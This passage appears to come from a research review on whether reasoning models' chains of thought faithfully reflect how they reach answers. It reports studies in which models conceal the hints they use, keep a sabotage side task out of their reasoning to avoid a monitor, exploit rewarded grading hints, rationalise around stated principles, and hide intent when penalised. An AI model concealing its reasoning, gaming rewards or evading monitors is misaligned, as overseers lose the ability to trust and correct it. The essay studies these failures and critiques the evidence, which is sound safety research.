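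Learned silence is different from deliberate concealment. An OpenAI study by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026), cited by Duzan and Cooper Stickland, found that reasoning models have difficulty controlling their chains of thought when instructions restrict what they may write. A model that omits a hint is therefore less likely to have deliberately kept it out of thousands of tokens. The finding doesn't make learned silence less likely, because a habit acquired in training doesn't require a decision or that kind of control.

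How well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning may also vary between models. In a sabotage test, Anthropic instructed models to complete a harmful side task without arousing a monitor's suspicion. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 26% of the time. Anthropic had tried to avoid directly rewarding or penalising the content of the reasoning. The company suggests that the omissions may come partly from an earlier stage of training, in which the newer models learned from reasoning written by previous models.

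## What does training contribute to the gap?

Anthropic could only suggest why Opus 4.6 wrote about its side task less often than Opus 4.5, because a new large model differs from its predecessor in many ways. A three-layer model that learns one kind of sum is small enough for researchers to retrain dozens of times, changing one part of training each time.

### When the problem is a better guide than the step

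Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained such models on arithmetic with a single written step:

a × b − c → d − c → o

The problem comes first, then a step that replaces the product with d, then the answer. Half the problems add c instead of subtracting it. The numbers run from 0 to 96 and wrap around, like hours on a clock. In 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96, the answer is 96 because 18 − 19 is one below 0, which wraps around to 96.

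Wang and colleagues corrupted some of the two million training examples by replacing numbers with random ones. They replaced a or b in the problem at one rate and d in the step at another, but always kept the answer to the original problem. A model learning to predict the next token could therefore calculate the answer from the written step, which they call *stepwise reasoning*, or from the problem while ignoring the step, which they call *skip-step reasoning*. To find out which a model did, they replaced d in the model's own step with a random number and checked whether its answer changed.

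With clean data, following the step and solving the problem directly both give perfect answers, so the data favours neither method. Wang and colleagues attribute the models' learning to follow the step to a *simplicity bias*, because the step leaves one operation to do, while the full problem requires two. They also found that models tolerated more corruption in the steps when the problem was longer, as in (a + b) × c − d, where skipping the step meant doing more work at once.

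The models kept following the steps as the researchers corrupted more of them, but abruptly stopped doing so past a threshold. The threshold also depended on how often the researchers corrupted the problems.

| Problems corrupted | Steps corrupted | When the two disagree | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | The problem is wrong about 11 times as often | To follow the step |
| 10% | 10% | Each is wrong equally often | To combine the two |
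| 1% | 10% | The step is wrong about 11 times as often | To skip the step |

The third column follows from the first two. In the last row, a model that ignores the step it wrote is making the best prediction available, because the problem has become a better predictor of the answer than the step is. The model still writes the step because the training text contains one.

The model in the last row first learned the format, then followed the step, then went through a mixed phase, and only later skipped the step. In the mixed phase, it answered normally when the problem and the step agreed, but spread its probability almost evenly over all 97 numbers when they disagreed. Its average uncertainty rose during this phase even though its training error kept falling.

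Wang and colleagues looked for the same transition inside the model. They measured the largest activation at the answer position in the last layer and the attention scores feeding that layer, then compared examples where the problem and step agreed with examples where they conflicted. The differences in both measures rose sharply and later fell, at the same points in training as the changes in behaviour. They interpret this as an internal consistency check, which they call implicit self-verification. The model's activations did differ when the problem and step conflicted, but this would happen in any model that used both. The researchers also intervened only on the written step, so it is unclear whether a separate check exists.

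A further experiment by Wang and colleagues is less convincing because it can't distinguish a model that ignores its step from one whose step doesn't affect the answer. They added problems with a shortcut, such as multiplication by zero, and report that models relied on their steps less when a shortcut was available. But if the last operation is "times zero", the answer is zero whatever the step contains. Across the three multipliers they count as shortcuts, a model that followed its step perfectly would keep the same answer about half the time when they replaced d.

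The main result supports a causal claim about training because the researchers changed one element and retrained. However, these models learned by imitation and never went through reinforcement learning. The nearest equivalent in a large model would be fine-tuning on worked solutions whose final answers are more reliable than their intermediate steps.

### Right answers with wrong traces

Wang and colleagues warn that prolonged training of this kind may make reasoning less faithful. Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, found the opposite trend. They trained 12-layer transformers on facts about 1,000 invented entities and on questions that combined those facts. In a typical question, the model has to write down the heights of three people before naming the tallest. The researchers included every individual fact in the training data but left a tenth of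 the entities out of the combined questions, then tested the models only on questions about those entities.

The researchers tracked what they call the unfaithfulness gap:

gap = accuracy of the answer − accuracy of the answer and trace together

The gap was near zero early in training, when the model got nothing right. It then widened, peaked and closed again as traces and answers came to agree. On harder questions, such as those with more people to compare, the gap grew larger and took longer to close. Pengmei and colleagues conclude that a model finds shortcuts to the answer before it learns to follow its trace, and that stopping training too early could leave it relying on those shortcuts.

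However, the gap counts wrong traces, and a model can reach a right answer by following a wrong trace. Suppose Alice is 65 inches tall, Bob 72 and Chloe 68, and a model asked who is tallest writes 70 for Bob. The trace is wrong, but Bob is still the tallest person in it, so the right answer follows from it. A model that had learned only to name one of the three would also be right a third of the time, with no shortcut beyond guessing. On sorting questions, the gap also arises because the researchers gave partial credit for answers but not for whole responses.

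The internal measurements don't establish what produced the early right answers. Once a model had written its trace, a probe could read the answer at every layer, whereas in a model trained to answer directly, the answer became readable only gradually, in later layers. One would expect this if the trace makes the problem easier. But tests of which internal states were necessary for the answer showed no clear pattern for comparison or sorting in the models that wrote traces.

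The two studies found different effects of longer training because their data differ. Pengmei and colleagues trained models on traces that were always correct, so learning to use them helped. In Wang and colleagues' data, a model benefited from learning to ignore the steps because they were sometimes worse evidence than the problem itself.

### What a reward on the answer leaves open

In both experiments, the written steps were themselves something the model had to predict. Reinforcement learning on answers removes that requirement. In the method behind *DeepSeek-R1*, each attempt at a question receives one advantage, A_i, based on whether its answer is right and its format correct. Leaving out the safeguards that keep updates small, training then changes the model's parameters in proportion to

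Σ_i A_i × Σ_t (gradient of the log-probability of token t in attempt i)

Training weights every token in an attempt equally, so it reinforces sentences that contributed nothing to the answer as much as sentences that led to it.

Suppose the prompt contains a hint that leads to the rewarded answer. The model mentions the hint in half of its attempts, and it reaches that answer 80% of the time whether or not it mentions the hint. Both kinds of attempt have the same average advantage, so training doesn't tend to make mentions more or less common. The rate of mentions can still drift by chance, or change along with another habit that affects the reward.

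Now suppose that attempts mentioning the hint reach the rewarded answer 80% of the time and silent ones 90%, perhaps because a model that writes about the hint sometimes decides not to trust it. The silent attempts then have an average advantage of about +0.14, and the others −0.14. Training makes silence more common, even though the reward is only for the answer. If mentioning the hint made success more likely, the same rule would make mentions more common. Rewarding answers therefore doesn't necessarily teach a model to conceal things, because the effect depends on which kind of trace succeeds more often.

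The set-up in *Do models say what they learn?* illustrates how little such rewards constrain the reasoning. A model reads loan applications, writes an analysis and recommends approval or rejection. It earns one reward for putting its reasoning and recommendation in the right tags, another for giving a valid recommendation, and a third for giving the correct one. The model could earn all three even if it rejected an applicant for one reason and wrote down another.

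### Harder problems and rewarded shortcuts

Yanda Chen and colleagues found in hint tests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned only a quarter of the hints it used, and they tested whether training could raise that rate. They reasoned that a model trained on problems too hard to solve without a chain of thought would rely on its chain of thought more, and so be more likely to mention a hint. They gave an earlier snapshot of the same model further reinforcement learning on difficult mathematics and coding, with rewards based only on outcomes.

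The prediction held at first. Anthropic reports that the rate of mention rose from its starting level by 63% on MMLU and 41% on GPQA. It then levelled off at 28% and 20%, respectively, and much more training did not raise it further. If the relative gains cover the whole rise, they amount to roughly 11 percentage points on MMLU and 6 on GPQA.

Training a model to need its reasoning on hard problems evidently carries over only partly to easy multiple-choice questions. This is unsurprising, because the hint still makes reasoning unnecessary there. The partial carryover counts against the view that outcome rewards always make traces less faithful.

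In another experiment, Chen and colleagues built training environments in which a hint pointed to a wrong answer, and they rewarded the model for choosing that answer. In one version, the hint was a piece of grading code. The model learned to exploit the hints on more than 99% of prompts, but in more than half of the environments it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Anthropic describes a medical question about which of four things increases the risk of cancer. The right answer is obesity, but a hint points to fish. The model writes a long explanation, then abruptly switches to fish without giving a reason. Feng and colleagues found the same kind of abrupt switch in instruction-tuned models that followed a user's suggestion.

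A rate below 2% is much lower than the 25% in the original hint tests, which suggests that the training made mentions rarer. The comparison is loose because the environments and hints differed. Mentions could also be rare without any concealment, because when using a hint is always rewarded, the model has no need to reason about whether to trust it. Someone could test this by rewarding use of the hint only when a second cue is present, so that the model would have to work out whether to use it.

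Deliberate control is also an unlikely explanation for the gap. Reasoning models struggle to follow instructions about their chains of thought, and The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that reinforcement learning on checkable answers cut their success rate more than tenfold. DeepSeek-R1 followed such instructions 0.1% of the time, the lowest rate reported, yet it failed to mention 61% of the hints it used in Chen and colleagues' tests.

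Training stages other than reinforcement learning also matter. *Where does hint following and concealment arise* tracks hint use across successive stages of training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example responses, the most common pattern was for the model to work out the right answer, point out that a planted metadata tag disagreed, and reluctantly give in to the tag. This happened in 49% of the responses examined. After the next stage, direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, the model followed hints slightly less often, but concealment rose back above 50%. The model no longer doubted itself openly and instead changed constants in its working without saying so.

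Training may contribute to the gap because people and automated judges tend to prefer confident-sounding responses. If a model learned to stop writing "this doesn't match, but I'll go with it", it would no longer disclose the hint, even if no one had meant to discourage disclosure.

### Reasoning towards a conclusion learned in training

A model can also learn a preferred conclusion in training and then receive a prompt that asks for the opposite. Howe and Carroll created this conflict in Llama 3 8B Instruct. In one setting, the model advised people choosing between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, and training favoured the immediate option. In each of ten rounds, the researchers sampled sixteen responses to each question, then trained the model towards the highest-scoring response and away from the lowest.

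They then tested the model with a list of principles in its prompt that called for the later option. As training progressed, the model followed the principles less and increasingly distorted them in its reasoning to fit the answer it had learned to give. In one response, it chose the immediate reward although the principles called for the greatest long-term benefit. It reinterpreted a principle about helpfulness and played down another about creating value, on the grounds that "I may not even need it in a year".

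Models behaved the same way in all five settings, including one where training favoured compliance with harmful requests. A model trained to favour safe options argued its way around principles that called for risk, and a model trained to favour risky options did the reverse. The cause therefore seems to be the conflict between training and the principles, not harmful content.

The training prompts did not include the principles, so the model never had to discuss them while it was being scored, and no reward could have favoured misreading them. Training changed which answer the model tended to give, and the model produced the strained arguments when prompted to justify that answer. This is good evidence that motivated reasoning can be a by-product of rewarding answers.

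The amount of motivated reasoning is harder to judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rated each chain of thought from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). It had access to the principles, and the reasoning usually makes clear which option the model will choose, so Gemini may have marked some responses down for disobeying the principles rather than for reasoning poorly. The ratings worsened at nearly the same pace as compliance fell. One of the researchers independently rated 50 responses and came within a point of Gemini on 46, but a person reading the same text could make the same error.

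The main test prompt also asked the model to state what it thought the right response was before going through the principles, which invites rationalisation. When Howe and Carroll instead told the model only to apply the principles, it complied more often, and motivated reasoning usually still trended upward, but less smoothly. They ran each experiment once and did not examine activations. The results show that training changes the reasoning, but not whether the written reasoning differs from the internal reasoning.

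### Inside a model trained to use hints silently

Singhal and Kumar looked for the internal change directly. They used reinforcement learning to make Gemma 3 1B exploit hints in multiple-choice prompts while writing plausible reasoning that never mentioned them. The trained model answered 98% of questions correctly with a hint and 38% without one, so it depended on the hints.

To find what training had added, Singhal and Kumar took cross-layer transcoders fitted to imitate the original model and applied them to the trained one. Where the transcoders reconstructed the activations badly, the trained model was presumably computing something the original did not. The largest discrepancies were at layers 20 to 23. Two features in earlier layers were active on every prompt tested in the trained model and on none in the original. Singhal and Kumar call these features candidate parts of a "hiding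 circuit".

Their strongest claim is that the model has a concealment mechanism that works the same way whatever the hint says. As proof, they cite a correlation of 0.971 between the pattern of reconstruction errors on prompts with a correct hint and the pattern on prompts with a wrong one.

The correlation doesn't prove that. Singhal and Kumar themselves report that the part of the change specific to hints was about ten times smaller than the total change from training, and that their method can't separate the reading of hints from harmless changes in format. Most of the reconstruction error is therefore common to all prompts. If the common part is ten times the size of the part specific to each condition, the two patterns will correlate at about 0.99 even when the specific parts have nothing to do with each other:

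r ≈ 1 / (1 + 0.1²) ≈ 0.99

We would expect a correlation of 0.971 from a model that had merely learned a new way of laying out its answers. Even a pattern that did come from the hints could reflect how the model reads and copies a letter, which it would do in the same way for right and wrong hints. That would not be a concealment mechanism, because copying a hint is separate from hiding it.

The two features have the same problem, because a feature that is active on every prompt after training might be responding to the new format, and its activity does not show that it keeps anything out of the text. None of the three reported findings comes from an intervention. A better test would suppress the features and check whether the model begins to mention hints while still using them. Comparing the model with a second one, trained on the same hints but rewarded for mentioning them, would rule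 out most of the changes unrelated to leaving hints unmentioned.

The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can produce a model that relies heavily on hints and never mentions them, and that existing tools can find roughly where training changed the model. Because the researchers set out to produce this silence about hints, the experiment provides little evidence of how often ordinary training produces it.

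### An answer stored by a wrong label

On the triangle problem, Opus 4.6 kept calculating 24 and writing 48, a rare visible example of a training effect in a large model. Anthropic calls this pattern *answer thrashing*. It saw a number of cases during training, as it had with Opus 4.5, often on problems where training rewarded a wrong answer. It did not see such distressed reasoning in ordinary pilot use.

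In the proposed explanation, the wrong label on the triangle problem strengthened whatever had led the model to answer 48. That would have been a direct association between the problem and the number, because the correct calculation gives a different answer. When the model was given the problem again, its stored answer would have conflicted with its valid derivation.

The attribution graph traced the 48 to a feature active during the problem statement. Anthropic also used an *activation oracle*, a model that answers questions about another model's activations. Given the activations at one token of the problem statement, the oracle produced the phrase "the standard answer is 48". Both methods indicate that the answer was available before any working. Like other tools that turn activations into prose, an oracle can produce false details, but it is unlikely to have produced that number by coincidence.

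Anthropic also found that features related to panic, frustration and apologies for mistakes were active during some of these episodes. These activations are weak evidence about the cause, because the panic feature was also active in many long traces that expressed no distress. Anthropic estimates that the panic feature appeared in about 0.5% of all reinforcement learning episodes.

The model was unusually open about the conflict in its trace but did not mention it in the response that followed. The response derived 24 in one line and gave the area as 48 cm² in the next. This is skip-step reasoning of the kind Wang and colleagues produced in their small models. The written step supports one answer, but the model takes another directly from the problem.

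The conflict is visible only because the label was wrong. If the label had been 24, the same training could have stored 24 just as firmly, and the derivation would have agreed with it. A reader would have seen a correct solution and had no reason to suspect the answer came from memory. Most labels in a training set are right, so stored answers may be far more common than answer thrashing. Researchers could confirm the cause by correcting the label, repeating the training and checking whether the model stops answering 48.

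### Scoring the reasoning itself

Rewarding only answers may let traces drift, but trying to correct this by rewarding or penalising what the traces contain can make it worse. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising models for "bad thoughts" about cheating did not stop most of the cheating and taught them to hide their intent.

Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, tried a narrower target with ProFIL, a method that penalises performative reasoning. They stopped an untrained copy of the model after each reasoning step and made it answer. They called the first step from which it answered correctly the *commitment point* and labelled every later step as performative. They then trained a probe to predict these labels from the model's activations, and froze both the copy and the probe.

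During reinforcement learning, the frozen copy reads each attempt that the model in training has written, and the probe scores it. An attempt keeps its reward only if its average score, p̄, is below a threshold τ:

reward = reward for the answer, if p̄ < τ; otherwise 0

Filtered attempts also have their advantage set to zero, so the model learns nothing from them directly. The table compares ordinary reinforcement learning with the filtered version. For the first, second and fourth tasks, it gives the share of traces that the probe flagged. For tool use, it gives the share of each trace that the probe flagged, averaged across traces.

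| Task | Flagged, ordinary training | Flagged, with the filter | Change in trace length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.6% | 0% | −19% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 26.7% | 7.6% | −4% |
| Tool use | 52.7% | 46.8% | −18% |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 1.6% | 0.8% | +5% |

Parekh and Goyal summarise these results as reductions of 11% to 100%. The 100% reduction is from three traces out of 500 to none, and the halving on MMLU-Redux is from eight to four. The uncertainty ranges for tool use overlap. Only the programming result is both large and clear, and it comes from a single training run in each condition.

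On programming, the filter cut the flagged share by nearly three-quarters but made traces only 4% shorter, so it did more than shorten the text. A separate model that Parekh and Goyal trained with a penalty on length wrote the shortest traces, yet the probe flagged 37.4% of them, more than after ordinary training. GPT-4.1, which judged 100 traces per condition without seeing the probe's scores, rated 49% as faithful after ordinary training and 73% after filtered training. The filter seems mainly to have stopped the model from deriving a finished solution again under a new heading. It is unclear whether the filter hurts accuracy, which peaked higher with it during training (37% against 30%) but was lower in the final test (18.3% against 21.4%).

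Whether such traces are more faithful depends on what they left out. Parekh and Goyal separate three questions: whether the model keeps writing after its answer is recoverable, whether the stated premises support the answer, and whether the visible steps caused it. Their method addresses only the first. Removing redundant text raises the share of steps that could have affected the answer, but it can't add a mention of an influence the model never disclosed. If a prompt's metadata contains the right answer, the model can answer correctly from the beginning, and the filter would favour a trace that gives the answer at once without mentioning the metadata.

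The labels also miss the most worrying cases, in which the model argues for a wrong answer it adopted at the start. A step counts as performative only after the model could have given the *correct* answer, so these traces have no commitment point and their performative share is zero by convention. This also weakens the paper's finding that traces with more performative text were more often correct (33% against 9% on programming), because by definition a trace can contain performative text only once the model could have answered correctly.

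The frozen copy sees only the words that the trained model wrote, so the probe's score also depends on that text and not on the trained model's own activations. A model could settle on its answer before the first word and learn to write a trace that makes the frozen copy seem undecided. Parekh and Goyal checked for this by training a new probe on the updated model, which gave similar results, flagging 29.0% of traces before filtering and 6.9% after. This makes simple evasion less likely on programming problems, but it does not show that the remaining steps produced the answer. Testing that would require changing those steps in the trained model and seeing whether its answers change.

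## Why have these findings not produced a general account of long traces?

Several obstacles to a general account are practical, and more computing power or better access to models would remove them. For example, researchers can change the steps of a long trace one at a time and rerun the model after each change, but this is slow. Other obstacles would remain even with unlimited computing power and the parameters of every model.

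### The cost of following a long trace

An attribution graph explains one output token. Nobody knows in advance which tokens matter, so a 10,000-token trace could need 10,000 graphs. People still group the features in each graph by hand.

Explaining a long trace would also require linking the graphs. Suppose a hinted trace ends in "Neptune", and the graph for that word leads back to the false claim that Jupiter takes 20 hours to rotate. Explaining the "20" takes a second graph, which may lead to the earlier remark that Jupiter is far larger, and so on until a graph reaches the expert's recommendation. The hint affects the activations that produce one sentence, and that sentence affects the activations that produce a later one, which can happen many times in a long trace. With the default settings, pruning a graph loses about 20% of the explanation. If the losses compound, a chain of ten graphs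 keeps only about 11% of it (0.8¹⁰).

Some of this loss may be avoidable. The graphs are incomplete partly because researchers replace a model's own neurons with features from a second network, assuming that single neurons are too tangled to read. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes this and argues that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. His preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B suggests that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the work an important update but not a sign that interpretability will soon be solved. Even if every neuron were readable, researchers would still have to work out how thousands of tokens connect.

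Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, tried to extend a circuit method along a whole chain of thought. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on simple arithmetic word problems. The model answered each problem twice, once after an example with worked steps and once after an example that gave only the answer. For every token of the worked solution, the researchers copied the output of one attention head at a time into the run without steps, at the position just after "The answer is". They then calculated how much of the benefit of the written steps this restored:

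recovery = (M_patched − M_without) / (M_with − M_without)

The margin M is the score of the correct answer minus the score of the best alternative. If M is −2 without steps and 6 with them, a patch that raises M from −2 to 2 has a recovery of 0.5.

Patching any single head had little effect on the model, and results for single tokens were noisy. The researchers therefore grouped the tokens by part of speech, picked the most influential heads for each group and patched them all together. This pushed the model towards the behaviour it showed with written steps, while patching in random activations did not. Disabling the heads disrupted the model's answers. Activations from a different problem had a weaker but still meaningful effect, so part of what these heads carry must be more general than the reasoning about one problem.

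The method covers every token of the chain of thought, but all the patches go to the start of the answer. It can find tokens whose activations help with the answer, but it can't show how one step led to the next or what shaped the steps. Dura and colleagues also state that their findings concern prompted chains of thought, not the traces of reasoning models. Patching one token position took about 30 seconds on one graphics processor. At that rate, a 10,000-token trace would take nearly three and a half days, even for this very small model.

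Resampling needs no access to activations, but it has its own costs. Take a trace of 10,000 tokens in 200 sentences, and rerun the model 100 times from each sentence. On average, about 5,000 tokens remain to be written:

200 sentences × 100 reruns × 5,000 tokens = 100 million tokens

Karvonen and colleagues give a price of $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus. At that price, one trace would cost $2,500. Open models are cheaper to run, but a general account needs many traces on many kinds of question.

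A hundred reruns are also too few to detect a small nudge. If the model gives the hinted answer about half the time, the measured difference between two neighbouring sentences has a standard error of about 7 percentage points:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.07

Cutting the error to 1 point, barely enough to detect a 2-point effect, would take 5,000 reruns per sentence and 5 billion tokens for the trace. Researchers can average over many similar sentences, as Macar and colleagues did with résumés, but they then learn about kinds of sentences rather than any particular trace.

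Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, avoid most of this cost with a method called AttriCoT. They delete one sentence at a time from a finished trace and calculate how the deletion changes the probability of each later sentence, without generating any new text. They then fit a linear model:

average log-probability of sentence t = Σ α_s × (prompt sentence s is present) + Σ β_r × (earlier sentence r is present) + constant

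The weights α and β estimate how much each sentence in the prompt and each earlier sentence in the trace contributed to sentence t. Computing them for the 200-sentence trace takes a little over 200 passes of at most 10,000 tokens each. In total, the model processes about 2 million tokens and generates no new ones.

AttriCoT also gives weights to the prompt's sentences, so it could in principle show which parts of a trace depend on a hint. But Wei and colleagues distinguish three levels of cause: the model's internal computation, the distribution of traces it might write, and the one trace it did write. AttriCoT covers only the last. It can show that a sentence would have been less likely without the hint, but not what the model would have written instead or whether that would have led to another answer. Redundant sentences are also a problem, because if either of two sentences is enough to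 produce the conclusion, deleting one changes little, and both can get weights near zero.

### One trace is one draw

When a model samples its tokens, each trace is a single draw from a probability distribution over possible traces. Suppose the model answers Neptune in 10% of runs without the hint and 40% with it. The hint caused the rise of 30 percentage points. If it never steers the model away from Neptune, about 30 of the 40 Neptune answers in 100 hinted runs are due to the hint, but there is no way to tell which 30.

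More computing power would not fully solve this. Researchers could rerun each trace without the hint, using the same random numbers, and see whether the answer changed. But the result would depend on how the software turns random numbers into tokens. Two sampling procedures can give every trace the same probability and still give different results for what the model would have written without the hint. So whether the hint caused a particular answer may depend on the sampling procedure as well as the model, while how much more likely the hint made that answer depends only on the model.

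This is an obstacle in principle, but it limits only one kind of explanation. It disappears when a cue always or almost always changes the answer. Haiku consistently worked backwards to whatever answer the user suggested, so the suggestion had clearly shaped the cosine. The obstacle is greatest when a hint shifts the odds moderately. A general account would then have to describe how the cue changes the whole distribution of traces, and a reader with one trace could learn only the probability that the cue had mattered.

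### When a test changes what it measures

To find out whether a written step matters, researchers often alter it and check whether the answer changes. They assume that the model treats the altered step as it would have treated the original. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Schrödinger's CoT* and found that it can fail.

In one experiment, researchers had GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, add three-digit numbers in written steps. For 111 + 435, the trace adds 400 to get 511, then 30 to get 541, then 5 to get 546. The researchers altered a digit in one step, for example turning 511 into 611, and checked whether the model's next number changed to match, here to 641. Averaged over five kinds of step, it changed to match 39.3% of the time. Even when the model only had to copy the finished sum, it copied the altered version about half the time and otherwise gave the original.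 Taken at face value, these results mean that the model often ignores its written steps.

Kang and colleagues suspected that the model was detecting the altered digit and using other information instead. They recorded its attention patterns on 20 ordinary addition problems and imposed them while it processed an altered step, which made it draw on the altered number about as much as it would normally draw on a correct one. For the second partial sum, the share of responses that followed the altered number rose from 21.1% to 73.3%. When they instead imposed patterns from runs that also contained an altered step, the share was 14.7%, so imposing attention patterns does not by itself produce the rise.

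The researchers also altered activations at a single layer instead of changing the text. The model mostly followed the alteration in layers 5 to 19 but kept its original answer if the change came earlier or later. This is consistent with the model checking for errors early and having less opportunity to adapt afterwards. When the researchers let the model continue writing freely, it pointed out and corrected the error in 44 of the 60 traces they read, which is further evidence that it detects the alterations.

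The study used one simple task and a fixed template for the traces, and most other steps showed a weaker effect than the second partial sum. It still makes some earlier results harder to interpret. For example, Gemma-2-9B rarely followed a corrupted step to a wrong answer on GSM8K, but it may still rely on the same steps when they are correct. Kang and colleagues also cite evidence that changing a representation that normally plays no role in producing the answer can activate a dormant route to it, so steering could seem more informative than it is.

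Part of this obstacle is unavoidable, because an intervention always puts the model in a state it would not otherwise have reached. But researchers can measure the side effects, as they did here with frozen attention patterns, and choose less conspicuous changes. For example, Macar and colleagues transplanted sentences the model itself had written, which should trigger less correction than a wrong digit in a sum.

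### Without a planted hint, nobody knows the cause

In a hint test, researchers know what changed the answer because they added it to the prompt. In ordinary use, the cause can be something nobody would think to test. Karvonen and colleagues describe a model that turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the prompt said "I love being accepted" instead, the story stayed a comedy.

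Their AI agent found this cause by editing the prompt. They used the measured effects of its edits, rather than its explanations, as ground truth for testing tools that read activations. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit changes how often a behaviour occurs. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed the rate by 15 points or less.

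A second agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions, it could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the target model's activations. The three tools were activation oracles, natural language autoencoders, and *sparse autoencoders*, which break an activation down into a short list of labelled features.

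The agent's predictions were no better with any of the tools than from reading the conversation alone, whether the target was Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B. The result was much the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and when Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool. Both targets answered without a reasoning trace, but the tools gave no advantage on a reasoning model either.

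The agent paid attention to the tools, and their output sometimes improved its predictions, for example by revealing a memorised association. In other cases the output misled the agent or lacked the relevant information, which cancelled the gains. The output nearly always described both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour. But the descriptions from the natural language autoencoder stated that this part of the prompt caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit changed the behaviour.

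This is strong evidence against assuming that a readable description of a model's activations will reveal why it gave an answer. It doesn't extend to steering and patching, which Karvonen and colleagues excluded because an agent that could intervene would come close to running the experiment instead of predicting its result, or to attribution graphs, which they did not test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did find a benefit from a natural language autoencoder, which also produces readable descriptions of activations. Agents with the tool outperformed agents without it when auditing a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. A trait instilled by narrow training may be easier to detect in the activations than an ordinary influence.

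Success with planted hints may not carry over to ordinary prompts either. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Peter Hase and Christopher Potts in which a training method for more faithful self-explanation gained 35 percentage points on hinted questions but only 2 on benchmark questions more generally. Karvonen and colleagues' own training carried over better between settings, as models that learned to predict the effects of edits to ordinary prompts also became better at predicting whether removing a hint would change their answer.

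Editing prompts reduces the problem of ground truth but can't eliminate it. The number of possible edits is unlimited, so an investigation can always miss a cause. An edit also identifies only a cause in the prompt. Two different internal routes could produce the same response to that edit, in which case the edit can't distinguish them.

### What researchers have been able to study

Limited access is a serious practical obstacle. Outside researchers can't read or change the activations of the strongest closed models, and they can't resample a trace that they see only in summary. Anthropic can do all of this with its own models, but others can't repeat the work.

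The table compares the main studies. "Neither" means the model had no special training for long reasoning. Qwen3-8B counts as distilled because it learned its thinking mode mainly from larger Qwen models.

| Study | Model | Training for long reasoning | Trace | Test of causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Neither | A few lines | Yes, on activations |
| Cox and colleagues, main tests | Five models, 1.5–9B | Neither | Short | Yes, on activations |
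| Kudo and colleagues | Nine models, 3–34B | Neither | A few lines | Yes, on activations |
| Dura and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Neither | A few lines | Yes, on activations |
| Wang and colleagues | Three-layer models | Neither | One step | Yes, by retraining |
| Mirtaheri and Belkin | Qwen3-8B and two others | Distillation (Qwen only) | Up to 2,048 tokens | No |
| Macar and colleagues, hints | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B | Distillation | Full reasoning trace | Yes, on the text |
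| Wei and colleagues | Four models, 8–14B | Mostly distillation | Full reasoning trace | Yes, on the text |
| Kang and colleagues | GPT-OSS 20B | Reinforcement learning | One line of sums | Yes, on text and activations |
| Boppana and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS 120B | Reinforcement learning | Full reasoning trace | No |
| Anthropic's audit | Claude Opus 4.6 | Reinforcement learning | Selected tokens | In part |

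Most experiments that intervene on activations have used models that write only a few lines of reasoning. Researchers have mostly observed models that write long traces after reinforcement learning, without intervening on them. There are two partial exceptions. Cox and colleagues steered GPT-OSS 20B with little effect, and Anthropic's steering of Opus 4.6 targeted only the model's awareness of being tested.

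Distilled models are an imperfect substitute for the original models because they can learn the style of another model's traces without the internal processes behind them. The small distilled models that Boppana and colleagues tested had less of the answer available at the start than R1 did. A finding about nudging in a 14-billion-parameter distilled model may therefore not hold for the original model.

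### Three candidate accounts

In *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) state that the field still lacks a unified mechanistic theory, but they offer a general explanation of unfaithfulness. A transformer follows several routes to an answer at once, such as memory, rules of thumb and step-by-step calculation, and combines them in its later layers. They call the chain of thought a "lossy projection" of the model's internal states because it is a single sequence of words and can report only part of this activity.

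This describes Haiku's addition of 36 and 59 well, but Pan and colleagues overstate the limitation when they write that a chain of thought can capture at most one of the simultaneous routes. A single sentence can report both, such as "I estimated about 92 and knew that the sum ended in 5."

The account's larger weakness is that it explains why a trace must leave something out but not why it leaves out the hint. Stating the hint takes only a few tokens ("The expert recommends Neptune"), and in Chen and colleagues' tests the traces that omitted the hint were longer than the ones that mentioned it. A fixed architecture also cannot by itself explain why a model acknowledges some hints more often than others. In Young's tests, the same Qwen model acknowledged a grading hint far more often than a professor's opinion, although its computation was parallel in both cases.

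Pan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tanneru and colleagues as evidence that the mismatch is hard to overcome. On complex tasks, models trained with a penalty for inconsistent explanations still gave plausible explanations that did not reflect the causes of their answers. But a penalty can teach a model to report those causes only if it measures them, and researchers don't have a reliable measure. The failure may therefore be due to the penalty rather than the architecture.

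A second candidate is accumulated bias, which extends the nudging account to long traces in general. It explains how a trace can reach a biased answer when no single sentence is false or decisive, and why the same hinted prompt leads to different answers in different runs.

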